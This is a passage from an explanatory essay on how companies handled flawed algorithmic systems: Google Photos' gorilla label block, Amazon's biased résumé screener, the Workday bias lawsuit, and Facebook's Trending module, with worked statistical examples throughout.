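Kayser-Bril is more cautious about the cause. The training data may have contained few Black people, the people who labelled the images may have applied racist tropes, or the engineers may not have built fairness into the model's objective. He argues that nobody outside the company can tell which without an independent audit. He also rejects the idea that such a label is a bug engineers can fix, because he sees it as a continuation of two centuries of institutional racism. He may well be right about where the association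 comes from, but better data could still make the error rarer.

By its own account, Google tried to repair its technology but kept the block anyway. Michael Marconi, its spokesman in 2023, told the Times that the company had improved the technology by working with experts and "diversifying our image datasets", Business2Community reports. He defended the block on the grounds that the benefit of the labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

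In 2018, while Google Photos found no gorillas, Google Assistant correctly identified one, and so did Cloud Vision, the image-labelling service that Google sells to businesses. Google plainly had models that could recognise a gorilla, which supports the view that it chose not to use that ability in Photos, where customers kept pictures of their families.

The difficulty was to avoid labelling people as gorillas, which a model can still do occasionally even if it identifies every gorilla correctly. The 2018 tests measured only the recognition of gorillas. Three years later, Kayser-Bril ran cartoon characters through Google's service, and the results suggest that some of the confusion remained in the product without the block. Google had a working gorilla detector, but that does not show it had fixed the mislabelling of people.

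Google could have restricted the ape labels instead of blocking them entirely. In 2020, its labelling service identified a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun", but as a "tool" once a light overlay covered the skin. Google apologised and kept the "gun" label, but now shows it only when the software's confidence is very high. It could have raised the threshold for "gorilla" in the same way, or suppressed the ape labels only in pictures that might contain a person. The second rule relies on the model to detect the person, however, and a model that has mistaken someone for a gorilla may well fail to do so.

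### Three million photographs without an error

To replace the block with any of these measures, Google would need to know that the error had become extremely rare. Suppose that a repaired model wrongly labels a person as a gorilla with probability p, and that testers run it on n photographs of people. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no error at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that p is below some limit, the testers need so many clean trials that a model at the limit would have passed with a probability of only 5%. They therefore set the expression equal to 0.05 and take logarithms. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, which gives

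p ≈ 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the error happens less than once in a million photographs requires testing about three million photographs without a mistake. If there is one mistake, the test needs about 4.7 million.

Even if the test found no errors, that result would be consistent with up to a thousand such errors in a service that handles a billion photographs of people. If WIRED's 40,000 images had all been of people and had produced no errors, the same service could still make up to 75,000. Google Photos is larger than that. Shah (2026) reports in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* that it has more than 1.5 billion monthly users and trillions of files.

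The three million photographs must also be well chosen. A hundred pictures from one birthday party share the same faces and lighting, so they provide far less evidence than a hundred independent trials. The test should focus on the people the error affects most and use the kinds of pictures they actually take. Rosenberg's team had trained the model on carefully composed images from the web and was pleased to find that it also worked on casual snapshots, but working well on average is a much weaker claim than one error in a million. If Google retrains the model, the old result no longer applies.

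The calculation is a limited argument for the block. It gives an upper limit on the number of errors, and the true number may be far lower, even zero. It also applies to every label, and no company tests "dog" to this standard, even though "dog" can be an insult too, as Damien's family found. The rule of three explains why Google could not promise that the error would never return, but whether Google needed to promise that depends on how bad the error is.

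Invented numbers can illustrate Google's reasoning. Suppose a billion photographs of people would produce 1,000 false gorilla labels, and customers also have 20,000 pictures of real gorillas. Blocking the label loses 20 correct labels for every insult it prevents, and most people would accept that trade. Now suppose a higher threshold would keep 15,000 of the correct labels and let through only 50 of the false ones. Compared with the threshold, the full block gives up 300 correct labels for each further insult it prevents, which is harder to justify but still defensible. However, Google would first have to show that the error rate was as low as 50 in a billion. That would take about 60 million trials without an error, for a label that few customers ever search for.

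Google's decision to block the labels therefore looks reasonable for the business, but it also shows a gap in the company's fine-grained control over the system. Google could probably make the error rarer, but could not easily show that it was rare enough. The BBC noted in 2015 that customers could remove wrong labels, which should help the app improve, but they could remove this one only after it had caused harm.

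### Facebook's "primates" prompt

Facebook made the same error in 2021 and responded more bluntly. In June 2020, the British newspaper the Daily Mail had posted a video on the site that showed a white man confronting a group of Black men celebrating a birthday, followed by an unrelated clip of police arresting a Black tenant at his own home. Some viewers got an automated prompt asking whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates". Darci Groves, a former Facebook employee, heard about the prompt from a friend and posted a screenshot in early September 2021, according to NPR's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021).

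Facebook apologised and disabled the entire topic-recommendation feature, which produced such prompts for every subject. A spokesperson told BBC News that the company had done so as soon as it realised what was happening, so that it could investigate the cause and prevent a recurrence (*Facebook apology as AI labels black men 'primates'*). Facebook could have followed Google and removed only "primates" from its list of topics. But few people would miss a prompt to watch more videos, whereas labels were one of Google Photos' main attractions. Disabling the whole feature also prevented it from producing other offensive prompts, which blocking one word would not have done.

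The video had been online for more than 14 months when Groves posted the screenshot, but the prompt may not have appeared for all that time, since Groves's friend had received it only the day before. Facebook learned of the error from a member of the public, as Google had in 2015.

### The block and Gemini-based search

Google has since added Ask Photos to its photo app, a search feature that uses Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models, to answer questions such as what someone ate on a trip to Barcelona. Google announced it in May 2024 and began early access in the United States that September. PhoneArena's *Gemini broke Google Photos search, and users aren't happy* reports that in June 2025 a manager on the product acknowledged problems with its speed and quality and said Google had paused the rollout.

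No published test appears to show whether the block on apes and monkeys still applied in Ask Photos in 2025 or 2026. The nearest thing to evidence is Shah's report that users in 2026 found the feature poor at simple tasks, such as finding a picture of a monkey at the zoo. A surviving block would cause that failure, but so would poor search in general, and the same users complained that Ask Photos could no longer find text in their pictures.

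The feature's design leaves both possibilities open. Google responded to early complaints by building the classic search into Ask Photos. The first page of results is usually enough for a simple search such as "dog", while Gemini keeps working in the background to narrow the results of a complex one, according to Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*. An old list of blocked labels could therefore still apply to a search for "gorilla", even if Gemini could describe the animal when asked a longer question. Since users can switch Ask Photos off and return to the classic search, anyone with a few zoo photos of gorillas could compare the two. If a search found the gorillas, that would show Google had lifted the block, but testing whether the original error was gone would take millions more photos.

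## Amazon's résumé-screening project, 2014–2017

Google blocked its photo app from displaying a few words. Amazon's engineers tried a similar fix on the input instead of the output, making recruiting software ignore a few words in résumés. Amazon later abandoned the software, which outsiders never had a chance to test.

Almost everything known about the project comes from Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources familiar with the work. Some details come from only one source, and the report contains no internal documents, test results or error rates.

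### What the insiders described

Amazon began the work in 2014, shortly before a hiring spree that more than tripled its headcount. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, wanted software that would search the web for promising candidates and score them from one to five stars. One insider described the ideal as an engine that would take 100 résumés and return the top five, whom Amazon would then hire.

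The team built 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The training data came from ten years of résumés, mostly from men. The models gave little weight to skills that most technical applicants shared, such as knowing a programming language. Fitted models normally do this, because a term that appears on nearly every résumé does little to distinguish candidates. More of the weight then falls on other terms, including those that reflect writing style. According to one insider, the models favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

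By 2015 Amazon knew that the scores for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. A résumé lost points if it contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Graduates of two women's colleges, which the insiders did not name, also received lower scores.

Dastin does not specify what outcome the models predicted, and later accounts differ. According to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, Amazon trained the models on its past hiring decisions. Goodman (2018), in the American Civil Liberties Union commentary *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, writes that Amazon trained them on the résumés of its existing engineers.

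The difference matters because a male majority among applicants would not by itself cause the penalty. Suppose 1,000 men and 100 women apply, and Amazon hires a tenth of each group. The word "women's" then carries no information about who gets hired, so a model that predicts hiring should give it no weight. For the models to penalize the word, Amazon must have hired women at a lower rate, or the models must have given higher scores for some kind of resemblance to a mostly male group. Goodman argues that software built to find résumés like those of current staff is virtually certain to reproduce the staff's demographics.

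### Why deleting a word was no guarantee

Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the particular terms it had found. The insiders told Dastin that the models might still sort candidates in some other discriminatory way. The risk comes from proxies, which are inputs that carry information about a trait missing from the data, such as sex.

An invented example shows how a proxy works. A firm has 1,000 past applicants for a job, 800 men and 200 women, all equally qualified. Its managers hired 20% of the men and 10% of the women. The firm fits a model that never receives the applicant's sex and uses only two terms from each résumé. "Women's" appears on half of the women's résumés and none of the men's. "Softball" appears on 60% of the women's and 5% of the men's, and the two terms appear independently of each other among the women. The managers ignored both terms. The model's score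 for a résumé is the percentage of past applicants with the same combination of terms whom the managers hired.

Every résumé with "women's" belongs to a woman, so these résumés score 10%. Résumés with only "softball" come from 60 women and 40 men. The managers hired 6 of these women and 8 of these men, so these résumés score 14%. Résumés with neither term come from 40 women and 760 men, and they score 19.5%.

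The engineers noticed the low score for "women's" and made the model ignore the word. Later they deleted the word from the data and retrained the model.

| Version of the model | Men's average score | Women's average score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms count | 19.2% | 13.1% | 6.1 points |
| Model ignores "women's" | 19.2% | 16.2% | 3.0 points |
| Firm deletes "women's" and refits the model | 18.7% | 15.1% | 3.6 points |

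Ignoring the word halves the gap. Refitting the model then widens the gap slightly, because the 60 women who listed both terms now count among the softball players, and the score for "softball" falls from 14% to 12.5%. "Softball" now partly stands in for the deleted word, though it has nothing to do with the job. Deleting "softball" too would close the gap, but only because the model would have no inputs left and would score everyone at 18%. Amazon's models had tens of thousands of other terms.

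The same reasoning works for any number of terms. If a model matches past hiring exactly, its score for a résumé x is

f(x) = q(x) − δ · p(x)

Here q(x) is the rate at which managers hired men with résumé x, δ is how much lower the rate was for women with the same résumé, and p(x) is the probability that the résumé belongs to a woman. In the example, δ is 10 points and three-quarters of the résumés that mention softball belong to women, so the refitted model deducts 7.5 points from all of them, including the men's.

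If the remaining terms did not predict sex, p(x) and the deduction would be the same for everybody. If they identified sex perfectly, the full 10-point deduction would return. If the managers had hired men and women at the same rate, δ would be zero and the proxies would do no harm. A model fitted to past hiring can therefore recreate a difference between men and women whenever the remaining inputs predict sex and past hiring favoured men.

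Picking only the top few candidates magnifies the effect of a small gap in average scores. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves of equal width, but the women's average is 0.4 standard deviations lower. A cut-off that passes 5% of the men would pass about 2% of the women.

Real proxies are harder to remove than "softball" because many of them are also relevant to the job. A candidate who "executed" a project may have more experience than one who "helped with" it, so deleting the verb could make the scores fairer but less accurate. Goodman lists possible proxies for race, including zip codes, languages and membership of a Black student union, but an employer hiring an interpreter has to consider languages. Researchers have developed methods for removing information about a trait from a trained model, but these can also make the model worse at tasks it did well.

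### Bias or bad recommendations

Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017 because executives had lost hope for the project, the insiders said. Dastin also reported that the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and that Amazon shut the project down when its results were "almost at random". Many retellings give bias as the only reason. Privacy International attributes the decision to Amazon's inability to rule out other kinds of discrimination, and Goodman attributes it to a gender problem that programmers could not fix, although both rely on Dastin's report.

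The dates support this second explanation. Amazon knew about the gender problem by 2015 but kept the team for perhaps another year or more, so discovering the bias did not by itself end the project. Amazon would have had a good reason to keep repairing the software if it had been picking excellent engineers, but it was failing at that main task and was hardly worth the effort.

The design of the models makes near-random results plausible. Dastin blames problems with the data without describing them, but splitting the work among 500 models would have left some with few past candidates to learn from. There were also 50,000 terms to choose from. Even if no term was related to being hired, a standard statistical test at the 5% level would flag about 2,500 of them by chance. Engineers can limit these false patterns in training, but this is harder with fewer examples.

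Scores can also be both nearly random and biased. A program that rolled a die for each candidate and subtracted one from every woman's result would be useless for finding engineers and would still disadvantage women. Amazon's two problems may have had the same cause, if the models had picked up habits of wording that had little to do with ability. The evidence suggests that bias was one reason Amazon closed the project, but perhaps not the decisive one.

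Unlike Twitter with its cropper, Amazon had tried a repair. The engineers could change how the models treated the terms they had found, but they could not guarantee that the models were otherwise unbiased. This is some evidence that they lacked fine-grained control, but it is limited because nobody has reported how hard they tried or whether they attempted anything beyond editing terms. Amazon also had little to lose by stopping, since no customers depended on the software.

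It is not known whether Amazon turned down any woman because of the software. Amazon told Reuters that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". The insiders said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied solely on them, and Amazon did not dispute that they had looked. These accounts could both be true if looking at the recommendations does not count as evaluating candidates. Even advice that recruiters are free to ignore can affect a decision. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, cite an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with the help of simulated AI that favoured candidates of some races. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. Dastin's report mentions no review of the candidates whom Amazon's models had scored, and organisations that drop an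 algorithm rarely reopen its past decisions.

### What survived at Amazon and elsewhere

One insider said Amazon kept a "much-watered down version" of the engine for routine chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles. Amazon gave up the original models, but another insider said it had formed a new team in Edinburgh to try automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity.

Dastin reports that in 2018 Goldman Sachs also had its own résumé-analysis tool, and LinkedIn was offering employers algorithmic rankings of candidates. By 2026, more than 80% of US employers and nearly all of the 500 largest companies were using AI in hiring, according to surveys cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). These figures cover many kinds of tools, some of which do not score applicants.

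A newer method of screening is to give the résumé to a general-purpose language model, which the employer need not train on its own past hires. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 such models. They created pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White, and asked each model whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs for about 6,000 real job postings.

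GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, approved White names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black ones, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap an earlier field experiment found among large US employers. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in how developers train models after the initial stage caused the reversal, but they did not test this. If they are right, developers can shift such a preference but may overshoot. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on either measure.

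These results do not rule out Amazon's problem. Both profiles in a pair list the same schools and jobs, so the test detects only the effect of the name. The refitted model in the softball example would pass because it does not use names and would deduct the same 7.5 points from two résumés that mention softball and differ only in name. Women would still score lower on average because they are more likely to play softball.

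Other tests suggest that the direction of bias depends on the details of the task. Kitahara and Yamaguchi gave six small language models 40 invented job postings and asked how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate. Women received lower scores when a posting used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and words such as "supportive" partly reversed the penalty. The job titles changed along with the wording, so the main comparison cannot separate their effects. The profiles also stated the candidate's sex, and a further test identified this label as the main cause of the differences, which makes the penalty easier to fix than one that works through proxies.

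*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to copies without them. One version of DeepSeek's model rated only female names higher, and only on a human-resources résumé. One of Google's models rated an underqualified candidate's résumé lower when it had a Black, Hispanic or White name. A single correction, such as adding half a point for every woman, would be wrong for many of these combinations of model, name and résumé.

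### The Workday lawsuit

The largest legal test of automated screening concerns Workday, whose recruiting software employers use to collect and process applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023 after applying unsuccessfully more than 100 times to employers that used the software. Some rejections came within hours, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs argue could have indicated his race, much as the two women's colleges indicated sex at Amazon.

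The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, the same method that Goodman blamed in Amazon's case. Workday disputes this. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes two tools that would carry quite different risks. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from a job posting and an application, then rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". If it only compares skills, it doesn't imitate past hiring decisions, but how it recognises skills could still favour one group's wording. The plaintiffs allege that the second tool, the Assessment Connector, learns which candidates an employer disfavours and recommends fewer people like them. That would repeat Amazon's problem, but Workday told the court that the connector only gives employers access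 to other companies' AI features.

Workday also told HR Dive (2026) that its AI recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics" such as race, age or disability. Even if this is accurate, it does not rule out the use of proxies, because the model in the softball example never received anyone's sex either. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software can screen people out through "proxy indicators" of illness, such as gaps in employment. She did not decide whether the software does this.

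The plaintiffs will find their claim hard to prove. Most applications end in rejection. BIN 1230 cites testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made some 27 million offers, or about one for every 13, so a long run of rejections does not by itself prove what the software did. Better evidence exists, but the plaintiffs cannot get it from Workday. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the company's bias-testing data, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. She also held that Workday need not produce its customers' applicant data, because its contracts say the customers own it, according to CDF Labor Law (2026).

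Workday's latest arguments rest partly on the fact that each customer decides whether to turn on the disputed features. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarises the company's filings of 10 November, reports that 112 of the roughly 600 employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations had enabled one. Workday argues that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from employers that had enabled a feature and those that had not. That would be expected if the features made no difference, but it could also happen if they changed which applicants got through and not how many. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it.

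More than 15,000 people have joined the case's age claims. On 9 March 2027, Judge Lin will hear Workday's request to break up that group and the plaintiffs' request to bring their other claims as a class. She will decide whether the applicants can sue together, without settling whether the software discriminated.

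## Facebook's Trending module, 2014–2018

Facebook changed its Trending module at least four times before removing it in June 2018, whereas Amazon's engineers made one known repair to their recruiting software before the company gave it up. The module was a short list of popular topics beside the main feed. Facebook launched it in 2014 to win users from Twitter by showing the most popular news at a glance, according to an Associated Press report carried by NDTV Gadgets 360.

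### How topics reached the list

People and software shared the work from the start. Facebook's vice president for global operations, Justin Osofsky, in *Information About Trending Topics*, described the process in May 2016:

1. An algorithm looked for words and names with many mentions on Facebook and a sharp rise in mentions over a short time. Another program scanned news sites for breaking stories.
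2. Reviewers checked that each topic was tied to a current event. People post about #lunch every day, but it isn't news. The reviewers rejected about 40% of the topics, mostly as noise, including "braised" and "DVD".
3. They wrote a short description, using information that at least three outlets from a list of more than 1,000 had reported.
4. If most of ten major outlets were covering the story, the reviewers marked it as important, which made it more likely to appear.
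5. A further algorithm personalised the list for each user.

Facebook never published the exact formula for the first step, and Lichterman (2016) doubted that more than a few outsiders knew it. But counting mentions doesn't require a learned system. A programmer can write the rule in a few lines and change it at will, so the later trouble had little to do with parameters nobody could interpret.

### The accusation of bias

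In May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo published claims by former reviewers, one of whom said colleagues often overlooked or suppressed conservative topics. Senator John Thune, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded an explanation.

In *Response to Chairman John Thune's letter on Trending Topics* (2016), Facebook's general counsel, Colin Stretch, reported that the company had found no evidence of systematic political bias but could not rule out isolated cases. Staff had examined 3,000 reviewer decisions and found that liberal and conservative topics were approved at "virtually identical" rates, according to eWeek's *Facebook to Thune*. Stretch conceded one possible distortion, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About "Trending Topics" Bias Allegations*: until July 2015, the guidelines had delayed or prevented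 approval of topics that major news organisations were not covering. Such a rule can hold back stories from small partisan sites even though it doesn't mention politics.

Facebook retrained the reviewers and dropped both lists of outlets, along with the importance markings. This made it harder to accuse the company of favouring the mainstream press. But the longer list had also been a safeguard against false stories, because known outlets had to confirm the facts.

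Other critics thought Facebook was giving up something valuable. A post on an LSE blog pointed out that scholars had worried for years about opaque algorithms distributing the news, and suggested that the discovery that Facebook used human editors might be welcome.

### Automation and the Megyn Kelly story

On 26 August 2016 Facebook stopped using people to write the topic descriptions. Users now saw only a topic and the number of people discussing it, and hovering over the topic showed an automatically selected article. Facebook's *Search FYI* says that automation would let Trending cover more topics and reach more countries, that the company made the change sooner because of feedback it received that year, and that the team would now make fewer individual decisions. The company laid off its contract editors the same day. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Eliminates Human Trending Topic Editors And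 Replaces Them With An Algorithm* puts their number at 15 to 18, and Lichterman at 26.

People still screened the topics, but under much looser rules. They had to accept any topic linked to three recent articles from any source, or to one recent article and five related posts, according to The Washington Post's *Facebook has repeatedly trended fake news since firing its human editors*. The old team could reject an article the software chose if it was biased, irrelevant or clickbait, but the new team did not vet the links.

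By the following Monday, the top article about the Fox News presenter Megyn Kelly falsely reported that the channel had fired her for supporting Hillary Clinton. NDTV Gadgets 360's *Three Days After Removing Human Editors, Facebook Is Already Trending Fake News* traces the story's origins. The site Ending the Fed had quoted a post from National Insider Politics, which had taken it from Conservative 101. Conservative 101's only news source was a *Vanity Fair* article about Kelly's contract that did not say Fox had fired her. All three sites used the same headline. Nobody outside Facebook knows which articles the screeners counted, but these three versions of the same false story would have satisfied the new rule.

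Facebook told the Post that the topic had met the conditions because there were enough relevant articles. The Associated Press' *Facebook changes to Trending Topics questioned after blunder* (2016) reports that the company also told CBS News that Facebook's editors had mistaken the story for a legitimate one. The failure therefore involved both the software and the remaining staff.

### Why a surge is poor evidence of news

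A count of mentions doesn't depend on whether the reported event took place. Suppose people normally mention a presenter 2,000 times an hour. A true report that her contract expires next year might raise this to 6,000, and a false report that her employer has fired her might raise it to 40,000. The false report would rank higher on both volume and growth. Posts denying it would also add to the count if they named her.

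A surge can even make a story less likely to be true. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a surging story is false are

P(false | surge) / P(true | surge) = [P(false) / P(true)] × [P(surge | false) / P(surge | true)]

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 stories, 950 are true and 50 are false. If 2% of the true stories and 20% of the false ones surge, the algorithm selects 19 true stories and 10 false ones. False stories then make up about a third of the selection, though they are only 5% of the set. Raising the threshold for a surge won't help if false stories still pass it more easily, as they may well do when they are written to be shared.

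Other signals of credibility take time to develop. In *Fake news is still here, despite efforts by Google, Facebook* (Ortutay and Nakashima, 2017), the search consultant Matthew Brown explains that links from authoritative sites help Google judge a page but are missing when news breaks. A list of trending topics has to work in those first hours.

### The Washington Post's log

The Post's reporters recorded the trending topics shown on four accounts every hour during workdays from 31 August to 22 September 2016. According to the Daily Herald's companion article, *Trending topics*, they included two dummy accounts and the unpersonalised list from Facebook's Mentions app to see more than one personalised list. They found five fabricated stories and three badly inaccurate ones, or about one every two workdays.

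One of the fabricated stories described the iPhone's magical new features and came from a site with "fakingnews" in its address. Another came from SportsPickle, a well-known satirical site. A person checking the sources, or a simple output block on satirical sites, would probably have caught both. Facebook had another warning on 9 September, when a tabloid article calling the September 11 attacks a controlled demolition appeared in Trending. *Facebook Pulls 9/11 Anniversary Topic after Promoting Conspiracy Article* (Morris, 2016) reports that Facebook removed the whole topic.

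The eight stories are a minimum, since the reporters did not watch the list at night, at weekends or on other people's accounts. The Post did not publish the share of matched articles that were false, so the eight stories do not give an error rate. On an ordinary day the software matched dozens of articles to topics, often without serious trouble. The log shows that the Kelly story was not an isolated accident, but the Post had no comparable log from the months before August to measure how much worse the list had become.

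Signal, a Facebook tool that showed topics before and after editors approved them, provides some evidence of the editors' value. The Post described the unapproved list as an indecipherable mass of place names, sports teams and conspiracies. Near the end of the reporters' experiment, Facebook began to label each automatically chosen text as coming from a "Popular article", which was accurate but didn't indicate whether the article was true.

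### The repairs of 2017

Facebook made a more substantial repair in January 2017. Will Cathcart (2017), in *Continuing Our Updates to Trending*, explains that a single popular post or article could previously make a topic trend. The new system considered how many publishers had posted articles about the topic and how much users reacted to and shared those articles as a group. Trending also used reports from users that stories were false. Facebook put a publisher's headline under each topic and gave everyone in a region the same list. Cathcart wrote only that the update "may" help against hoaxes.

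Counting the publishers that run a story helps if they check it independently. Suppose each of three publishers has a 10% chance of running a falsehood. If their decisions are independent, the probability that all three run it is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If two copy whatever the third publishes, the probability is 10%. The Kelly story spread through this kind of copying.

The old requirement of three outlets from an approved list had limited this risk, but Facebook did not bring the list back. When it added a row of articles from other publishers in May, Ahmadi and Angelo (2017) stressed in *Update on Trending* that there was no predetermined list of eligible publications. The software ranked articles partly by engagement with the publisher overall, which favours popular sites even if they are unreliable.

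It is uncertain whether the repairs worked. CJR's *Facebook kills its Trending Topics feature* (2018) says that the algorithm improved over time but gives no measurements, and nobody appears to have repeated the Post's log. *The Fake News Spreading Plague* (2017) argues more broadly that independent researchers need Facebook's data to evaluate such interventions.

Reports of individual failures continued. In October 2017 the advocacy group Media Matters noted in *Las Vegas shooting shows Facebook, Google, and YouTube's misinformation problem* that the Trending page included several articles about the shooting from Sputnik, a Russian state-funded outlet. The following January, a train carrying Republican members of Congress hit a truck. The Daily Beast's *Facebook Pushes 'False Flag' Amtrak Conspiracies in Trending Section* found posts on the topic's page that blamed Hillary Clinton or left-wing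 saboteurs. In February 2018 David Hogg, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, became a trending topic, and CNN (2018) found that several of the top results for his name called him a paid actor.

In all three cases, the topic was real and the questionable material was attached to it. The January repair had changed how Facebook chose topics, and it may have worked for that purpose. But the page behind each topic also included a section of posts by ordinary users, which counting publishers did not check. Facebook called this essentially a comments section and promised to "fix the product".

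### Disagreement about the right list

A list of trending topics has no correct version that nearly everyone can agree on, unlike the label for an urn that an app calls a cocktail shaker. Culture Digitally's *Algorithm [draft] [#digitalkeywords]* (2014) observes that many algorithms have to choose among results that no one can certify as correct. The Social Media Collective (2016) asked whether people were judging Trending against activity on Facebook, Twitter's list or the major news sites.

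Facebook wanted the list both to measure what its users were discussing and to report important events, and it also promised a platform for all political ideas. As a measure of discussion, the list should have included Megyn Kelly even though the story that made her popular was false. It should not have been personalised, because a list adjusted to each person's interests does not measure activity on the whole site. Reporting important events required somebody to judge importance, and the reviewers' markings were a reasonable method.

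Bandy and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Auditing News Curation Systems*, compared two lists that Apple News ran side by side. Over two months, the human-edited Top Stories drew on a more diverse and evenly balanced range of sources and included more news about policy and international events. The algorithmic Trending Stories included more about celebrities and entertainment. Some readers might prefer the algorithmic list, and it could have this mix of stories without containing any errors.

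Accuracy and political balance can also conflict. Suppose 100 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning topics surge, and 10 on one side and 30 on the other rest on fabricated stories. A perfect fact-checker would approve 90% of the topics on one side and 70% on the other. In a check like the one Facebook ran for Thune, this 20-point gap would look like political bias. To equalize the approval rates, the checker would have to reject 20 true topics, approve 20 false ones, or do some of each.

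Facebook had reason to fear this conflict. Uproxx, summarising a *WIRED* investigation, reports that pro-Trump fake news flooded Facebook late in the 2016 campaign and that the company was too afraid of appearing biased against conservatives to act. Nearly a dozen current and former employees described this wariness as the most important consequence of the Trending controversy. Even choosing credible sources was political. Ortutay and Nakashima note that Gateway Pundit, which published a false story about the Las Vegas gunman, had more than 620,000 Facebook fans and had been invited to White House briefings.

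This explains why each repair brought a different complaint. Editors and lists of outlets exposed Facebook to charges of political bias, and looser screening let in hoaxes. Still, disagreement doesn't excuse every failure. A fabricated report of a dismissal isn't news by any plausible standard. Facebook could have controlled that error by restoring the editors' power to reject such articles, but it was unwilling to accept the political consequences.

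### The reasons for removal

Facebook announced on 1 June 2018 that it would remove Trending. In *Removing Trending From Facebook*, Alex Hardiman, the company's head of news products, gave low use as the reason. Only five countries had the module, and on average it brought news publishers less than 1.5% of their clicks. According to the company's research, people had found it "less and less useful".

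The Associated Press instead linked the removal to a history of false news and accusations of political imbalance. It concluded that Facebook seemed to have decided these problems were not worth fixing for such a small benefit. Hardiman told the agency that the company had better ways to invest its resources, which fits both accounts. CJR also doubted that low use was the only reason.

Facebook's figures make it plausible that the company had little to lose by removing Trending, but they don't explain why so few people used it. Facebook chose where to offer the module and had automated it partly to reach more countries, yet it listed five countries in January 2017 and still had five at the end. Most people used Facebook on phones, where they had to tap the search bar to find Trending, and Ahmadi and Angelo acknowledged that users regularly complained about this. The 1.5% average is also hard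 to interpret without knowing whether it included clicks in countries that never had the module.

A sharp fall in traffic after the editors left in August 2016 would suggest that automation had made the list less useful, and the company's explanation would then overlap with the Associated Press's. A steady decline from 2014 would suggest that the cause was the design or users' changing habits. Quartz asked whether traffic had been higher under the human moderators, but a Facebook spokesperson declined to comment. Even full traffic figures would not show whether Facebook would have kept an equally unpopular feature that had caused no scandals.

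Frank Pasquale, a law professor who studies algorithms, welcomed the removal of Trending. He told the Associated Press that choosing news requires broad judgment about context and possible manipulation, whereas algorithms suit narrow, well-defined tasks. He also criticised Facebook for treating its changes as separate bug fixes without explaining what it was trying to achieve.

Facebook named three replacements, all still in testing or preparation. Publishers could put a "breaking news" label on their own posts, a section called Today In collected local news and official updates, and a section of the video service Watch would carry news programmes. The main feed continued to rank news and other posts. Hardiman said the new approach left more editorial decisions to news organisations. But Facebook was testing the label with only 80 publishers, so it still had to decide which outlets could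 use it, two years after dropping its lists of outlets from Trending.

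## Two forecasting systems that were closed: Google Flu Trends and Zillow Offers

A forecast is easier to judge than Facebook's choice of topics, because people can eventually compare it with what happened. Google Flu Trends estimated how much flu was going around, and Zillow Offers bought houses based on predicted prices. Both made errors that outsiders could measure. Google closed Flu Trends in 2015, and Zillow closed Offers in 2021.

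### How Google estimated flu from searches

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly reports from doctors on the share of visits that are for flu-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. The figures come out one to two weeks late, whereas ill people search the web at once. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe how Google used those searches to estimate the CDC's figure with a delay of about a day:

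1. They took the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and calculated each one's share of all searches, week by week, from 2003 onwards.
2. They tested every query separately in each of nine regions to see how closely it followed the CDC's figures. This meant fitting 450 million small models.
3. They ranked the queries by their average correlation with the CDC's figures and tried adding up different numbers of them from the top. A total of the best 45 gave the most accurate estimates for data held back from the fitting.
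4. They fitted one equation to this total, using 128 weeks from each region, or 1,152 data points.

The equation was

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

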